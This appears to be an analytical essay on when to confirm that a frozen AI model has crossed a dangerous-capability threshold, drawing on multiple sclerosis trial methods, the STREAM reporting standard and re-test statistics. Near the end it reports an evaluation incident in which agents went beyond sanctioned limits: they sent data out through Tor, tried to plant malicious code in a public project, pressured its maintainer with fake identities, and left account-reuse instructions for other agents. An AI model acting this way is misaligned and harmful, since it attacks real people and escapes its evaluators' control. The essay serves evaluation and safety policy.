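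Astra's attack on the browser was a supervised exercise, so STREAM doesn't strictly apply to it. But the comparison shows which details are missing:

| What STREAM asks for | What OpenAI disclosed about the browser attack |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model | The name Astra, but no specific version |
| How testers brought out its best performance | The agent software, effort setting, tools and number of subordinate agents |
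| Number of runs | Two successes, but not the total number of attempts |
| Results that would rule the capability in or out | The wording of the threshold, but not how many systems count as "many" |
| Conditions that would disprove the conclusion | None |

The last two rows matter most for a re-test. If OpenAI had stated in advance what would count against a Critical rating, another tester could look for that result. Without such a statement, a failed re-test is hard to interpret, because OpenAI could attribute it to weaker methods or a harder target, and a critic could cite it as evidence that the rating was wrong. STREAM also asks developers to state whether they registered these conditions before testing, because a condition chosen afterwards can be adjusted to fit the results.

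OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists evaluations that informed the Critical cybersecurity assessment separately from "additional informational assessments", which makes it easier to see which results a re-test should try to reproduce. STREAM also includes questions about how the evidence supports the overall conclusion, whether there were notable disagreements about it, and how much time reviewers had to interpret the results before release.

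Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. OpenAI didn't name the browser or the operating system because the flaws might remain unpatched, and a full account of a biological test could help someone build a weapon. In such cases, STREAM recommends that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body in the report. The body could then check the number of attempts, the model version and the reasons for the rating.

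## Which lessons carry over, and what a confirmation rule for AI would need

A multiple sclerosis trial and a test of a frozen AI model differ most in what can change between tests and in whether there is a comparison group.

| | Multiple sclerosis trial | Dangerous capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What testers measure | A neurologist's rating of disability | Success on tasks that stand in for a harmful ability |
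| What can change between tests | Nerve damage, inflammation, age, treatment | Only the test conditions, if the developer freezes the weights |
| Sources of error | Examiners' judgement, good and bad days, a misleading baseline | Chance in the model's output, flawed tasks, biased graders, weak elicitation |
| Comparison group | Patients assigned at random to another treatment | Usually none, though testers can run an older model on the same tasks |
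| Cost of a false crossing | A needless change of drug, or a larger trial | A delayed release, blocked researchers, wasted security work |
| Cost of a missed crossing | A patient stays on a drug that isn't working | Attackers get a dangerous model without adequate safeguards |

A missed crossing can be harder to correct than a missed worsening in a patient. A neurologist can correct the mistake at the next visit, but a developer may by then have published the model's weights, which nobody can recall.

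### What carries over

In both fields, a confirmed result can later reverse, but the causes differ. A developer therefore can't use the reversal rate of up to 30% that Kalincik and colleagues found in patients to estimate how many of its own confirmed crossings are false.

In both fields, the number of crossings also depends on how a crossing is defined. Bsteh and colleagues counted between 697 and 2,352 worsening events in the same Austrian records, depending on the definition. Even a proposed standard definition of PIRA left enough details open to allow 144 versions, and PIRA's share of all events ranged from 60% to 86% across them.

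The definition can even change whether a drug appears to work. *Uncovering a bias in estimated treatment effects on PIRA in multiple sclerosis* applied several definitions to the same two trials. The drug reduced the rate of PIRA by 27% under one definition but by 17% under another, and the smaller reduction could have been due to chance. Whether an AI model crosses a threshold can similarly depend on interpretation if the threshold doesn't specify the number of attempts, the token budget and how to count refusals. For example, a model that succeeds in three of ten attempts crosses a threshold that requires one success but not one that requires five.

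More frequent testing produces more crossings and more reversals. According to *Using the Progression Independent of Relapse Activity Framework*, researchers need more visits than ordinary care provides to detect PIRA reliably, and the number of events they record depends on how long they follow patients. Suppose two AI developers have identical models of the weaker kind in the 100-task example, which cross the threshold in 18% of runs. A developer that tests twice a year has a 33% chance of seeing at least one crossing in a year, while one that tests monthly has a 91% chance. If regulators counted crossings without counting runs, the more careful developer would look more dangerous.

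Repetition doesn't remove an error that the tests share. Healy and colleagues found that about half of the patients with confirmed worsening later dropped back below the threshold. Requiring a raised score at three consecutive visits instead of two hardly changed the results. Leaving out visits during relapses didn't help either, and patients whose scores dropped back were not significantly more likely to have changed examiner.

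Healy and colleagues thought the reversals were probably real fluctuations in the disease. But the examiners could see the patient's earlier scores, and an examiner who knows the last score was 3.0 may be inclined to give 3.0 again. In the same way, the first grader's marks on an AI model's answers could influence another grader who sees them.

### Where the comparison fails

A frozen model does not recover between tests, so developers have no reason to copy the 3- or 6-month wait used in multiple sclerosis trials. Testers can often repeat an automated run within hours, whereas the median gap between scores in the registry that Kalincik and colleagues used was 6.6 months.

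A model's later failures can't undo a genuine success. A multiple sclerosis patient who was worse for eight months and then recovered was scored correctly each time, but she didn't have the permanent damage the trial was looking for. With a model, one success may be what the testers were looking for. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task conclusively establishes an ability, and so sets a lower limit on what the model can do.

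Kimi K3, for example, succeeded once on the simulated network The Last Ones, and its failures on ExploitBench don't cancel that success. UK AISI and CAISI found that it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of exploit, for any of the 41 software flaws in ExploitBench. The strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

A lower limit applies only to the kind of task the model completed. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had left open, so the success doesn't show whether Kimi K3 could attack a bank. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives a similar example from biology. A model that can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols may still be unable to help someone work out why an experiment failed.

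Developers can't rely on randomisation either, because a developer judging one model has no control group in which the same errors occur. The nearest substitute is an older model that testers already know to be below the threshold. If the older model also crosses it, the tasks are probably too easy or the grader too lenient. If the older model stays below, the testers have ruled out some errors but not all, since a grader can be more lenient towards one model than another.

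### The cost of waiting

In the 100-task example, requiring a second crossing prevents most false alarms, but it raises the share of stronger models missed from 13% to 25%.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of each mistake. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) uses a standard formula from decision theory for approving an industrial process. Applied to AI, it would clear a model only if the probability that the model is dangerous is no higher than

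cost of a needless restriction ÷ (cost of a wrong clearance + cost of a needless restriction).

If a wrong clearance is ten times as harmful as a needless restriction, a developer should clear a model only when the chance that it is of the stronger kind is below 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. Suppose a model crosses the threshold once and then scores below it. If half of all models are of the stronger kind, the chance that this one is remains 44%, and the developer should keep its safeguards. It would take three failed runs in a row to bring the chance below 9%. If only one model in ten is of the stronger kind, the chance after a single failed run is 8%, just low enough to clear the model. A rule that requires two crossings would clear it in both cases.

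Delay also has a downside. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how late testers notice a crossing. It uses a single number, which rises over time, to represent how dangerous AI systems are. Each test checks for danger at a particular level, and the testers' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. If the tests have a constant sensitivity k, there is an e^(−kd) chance that testers still haven't noticed a crossing when the true level is d units past the threshold. Their estimate is also about 1/k too low on average, so less sensitive tests lead to longer delays and larger underestimates.

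In one of their illustrations, danger rises by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, and the threshold is at 5. With sensitive tests, testers notice the crossing half a step late on average. With tests a quarter as sensitive, they notice it 1.5 steps late, and have nearly a 10% chance of not noticing it by the end of the scale. If testing also becomes much weaker above level 6, that chance rises to 40%.

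We can add confirmation to Bova and colleagues' model, which didn't include it, by requiring two separate detections. The chance of missing the crossing then becomes e^(−kd) × (1 + kd). Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the delays in their illustration. At the lower sensitivity, requiring a second detection raises the chance of missing the crossing from 8% to 29%, and the average delay when testers do notice it grows from about 1.5 steps to 2.6. At the higher sensitivity, the delay grows from half a step to one step, and testers still almost never miss the crossing. Confirmation therefore adds more missed crossings and more delay when the tests are less sensitive.

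This calculation makes confirmation look somewhat worse than it is. Bova and colleagues assume that tests never give false positives, so a second detection has no benefit in their model. Their model also requires the second detection to come from a different test, after the technology has advanced further. If testers re-run a frozen AI model, they may lose only a few days. The delay becomes serious when confirmation requires recruiting novices for a laboratory study, finding an outside evaluator or building new tasks.

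Waiting as long as clinical trials do to confirm a change would be a serious drawback at the current rate of AI progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models beat that trend. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six.

Meanwhile, other developers would be catching up. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. A developer that took six months to confirm a crossing might finish just as a freely available model reached the same level. If the model being tested is itself open-weight, even a week can be too long to spend on confirmation. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July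 2026, four days before its developer's planned deadline for releasing the weights.

### Acting on the first crossing

A developer could instead apply safeguards after the first crossing and use re-tests only to decide whether to lift them. The developer can remove the safeguards later if the crossing was false, but waiting for re-tests before applying them could allow an attack that can't be undone.

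This order also gives the developer a better incentive. Bova and colleagues warn that people may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then work to justify dismissing it, especially when a deadline is near. If safeguards are required only after a second crossing, a company eager to release its model has a reason to do the second test badly, whereas a company with safeguards already in place has to produce good evidence to remove them. OpenAI acted in roughly this order in August 2026, when it tightened security around Astra while saying only that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities.

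The main objection is that many first crossings are false. If one model in ten is of the stronger kind, about two-thirds of the models that cross once are of the weaker kind. Each false alarm can hold up a release and stop legitimate security researchers or biologists from using the model. After several false alarms, staff and officials may stop taking alarms seriously and may not respond to a true one. The formula for weighing mistakes leaves out this effect because it treats each decision separately.

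Acting early can also make re-testing harder. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that OpenAI was tightening its restrictions on testing the model. If a single crossing always leads to expensive measures, developers also have a reason to test less often or less thoroughly.

A stricter statistical rule would reduce false alarms but miss more real threshold crossings. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) simulated a rule that judges differences between language models against the range of their repeated results. The rule gave a false positive 1.2% of the time with three repeats, and less than 0.01% with five or more. But it detected a true difference 80% of the time only if the difference was at least 4.65 times the standard deviation of the noise. If such a rule were applied to a danger threshold, it would reliably detect only models far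 above the threshold.

The case for acting first is strongest when re-tests are quick. A false alarm then restricts access for a few days, which most companies and their customers can tolerate. The case is weaker when the only good re-test is a study with human participants that takes months, since a harmless model could stay restricted throughout. A developer could then limit the first response to measures that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, such as tighter security around the weights and identity checks for users who want help with dangerous subjects. It could save more disruptive measures, such as halting a training run, for stronger evidence.

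### A workable rule

For a threshold of 50 successes on 100 tasks, the rule could be:

1. The developer records which weights, instructions, tools and token budget it used, and keeps that version of the model unchanged.
2. If the model crosses the threshold once, the developer applies temporary safeguards immediately.
3. Testers run the model ten more times, with 100 new tasks each time, and publish every score.
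4. A second grader marks the answers without seeing the first grader's marks, and a person settles any disagreements.
5. The developer lifts the safeguards only if the model solves 473 or fewer of the 1,000 new tasks.
6. Testers also give ten more runs to models that narrowly missed the threshold, and the developer adds safeguards if a model solves at least 500 of the 1,000 tasks.

The limit of 473 comes from a simple requirement. A model whose true success rate is exactly 50% should have less than a 5% chance of losing its safeguards. The number of runs makes little difference to the stronger models, which almost never lose their safeguards by mistake, but it matters a great deal to the weaker ones:

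| Extra runs | Highest total that lifts the safeguards | Weaker models that lose their safeguards | Stronger models that lose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87 of 200 | 36% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 231 of 500 | 72% | less than 0.01% |
| 10 | 473 of 1,000 | 93% | less than 0.01% |

With only two extra runs, most false alarms would become permanent. The totals leave out the original run because testers re-test a model only if that run's score was high, and including it would count the lucky score again.

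The model has to stay the same because further training can change its score, as it may have done between the two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested.

Re-testing on new tasks keeps a lucky set of tasks from producing the same false crossing again, but good tasks are expensive. AISI's suite of shorter cyber tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, so nobody could draw 1,000 new tasks of that length from it. A developer with too few tasks would have to accept a smaller re-test and keep some unnecessary safeguards.

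The second grader should be a person or a different kind of model from the first grader. With the lenient grader from the earlier example, about 1% of the weaker models would lose their safeguards after ten runs, instead of 93%. For long tasks, a grader also needs to follow what the model did. AISI's free tool Transect helps evaluators check their interpretation of an agent's work against the transcript.

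Step 6 is needed because re-testing only the models that crossed can withdraw crossings but never add them. Some models that fell short were unlucky. If the two kinds of model are equally common, about a quarter of those scoring between 45 and 49 are the stronger kind. A total between 474 and 499 leaves the earlier verdict in place, so that a model close to the threshold doesn't keep gaining and losing safeguards.

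Reporting changes in both directions also measures the test's noise, as the improvement comparison does in multiple sclerosis. The result is easier to interpret with a frozen model, because no real improvement is mixed in with the errors.

The developer should register the rule before the first run. Bova and colleagues similarly recommend registering new tests in advance, along with the results to expect if current estimates of danger are accurate and if they are biased. A developer that doesn't like its ten-run total shouldn't try again under the same limit. It could divide the 5% allowance between attempts, as Chettupalli and Dingari proposed for resubmitted agent skills.

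A threshold that a single success can meet needs a different test for reversal. The developer should lift the safeguards only if it finds that the success wasn't genuine and that the model can't produce a genuine one. Showing the second takes many runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the rule of three, by which an event that never occurs in n independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. An exact calculation shows that ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers would need 299 failures in a row.

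### The risk of testing again

Every extra run of a dangerous test is another chance for something to go wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine comparison of two simulated networks in which AI agents acted against real people. AISI ran seven models on the networks, 122 times in total. The models had internet access, as a human attacker would, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

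On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

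Faulty test instructions were partly to blame. In a number of runs, they made the task seem impossible unless the agent went beyond what the testers intended. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. At that rate, a ten-run re-test under the same conditions would have about a 90% chance of at least one such action. The true chance could be quite different, because most of the actions belonged to one connected series of events.

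The runs were also connected because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Testers normally assume that a frozen model begins each run with no trace of the last one. That assumption can fail when agents have open internet access, so a second success meant to confirm the first may depend on what the first run left behind.

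AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that AISI had since tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, and that it could resume most of its testing. During the pause, OpenAI released Astra, which it had judged to be Critical. If OpenAI's safeguards had depended on AISI first confirming that judgement with its most dangerous tests, they would have come too late.

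Simulations can make re-testing safer because testers can observe dangerous behaviour without exposing real people to it. In September, for example, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulated setting. But a model tested without internet access lacks tools that an attacker would have, and may score lower for that reason alone. A developer shouldn't lift safeguards because of such a score unless the original test had the same restrictions.

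When one success is enough to cross the threshold, testers can often avoid the risk by reading the transcript of the original run instead of running the attack again. The transcript may show whether the model solved the task honestly.
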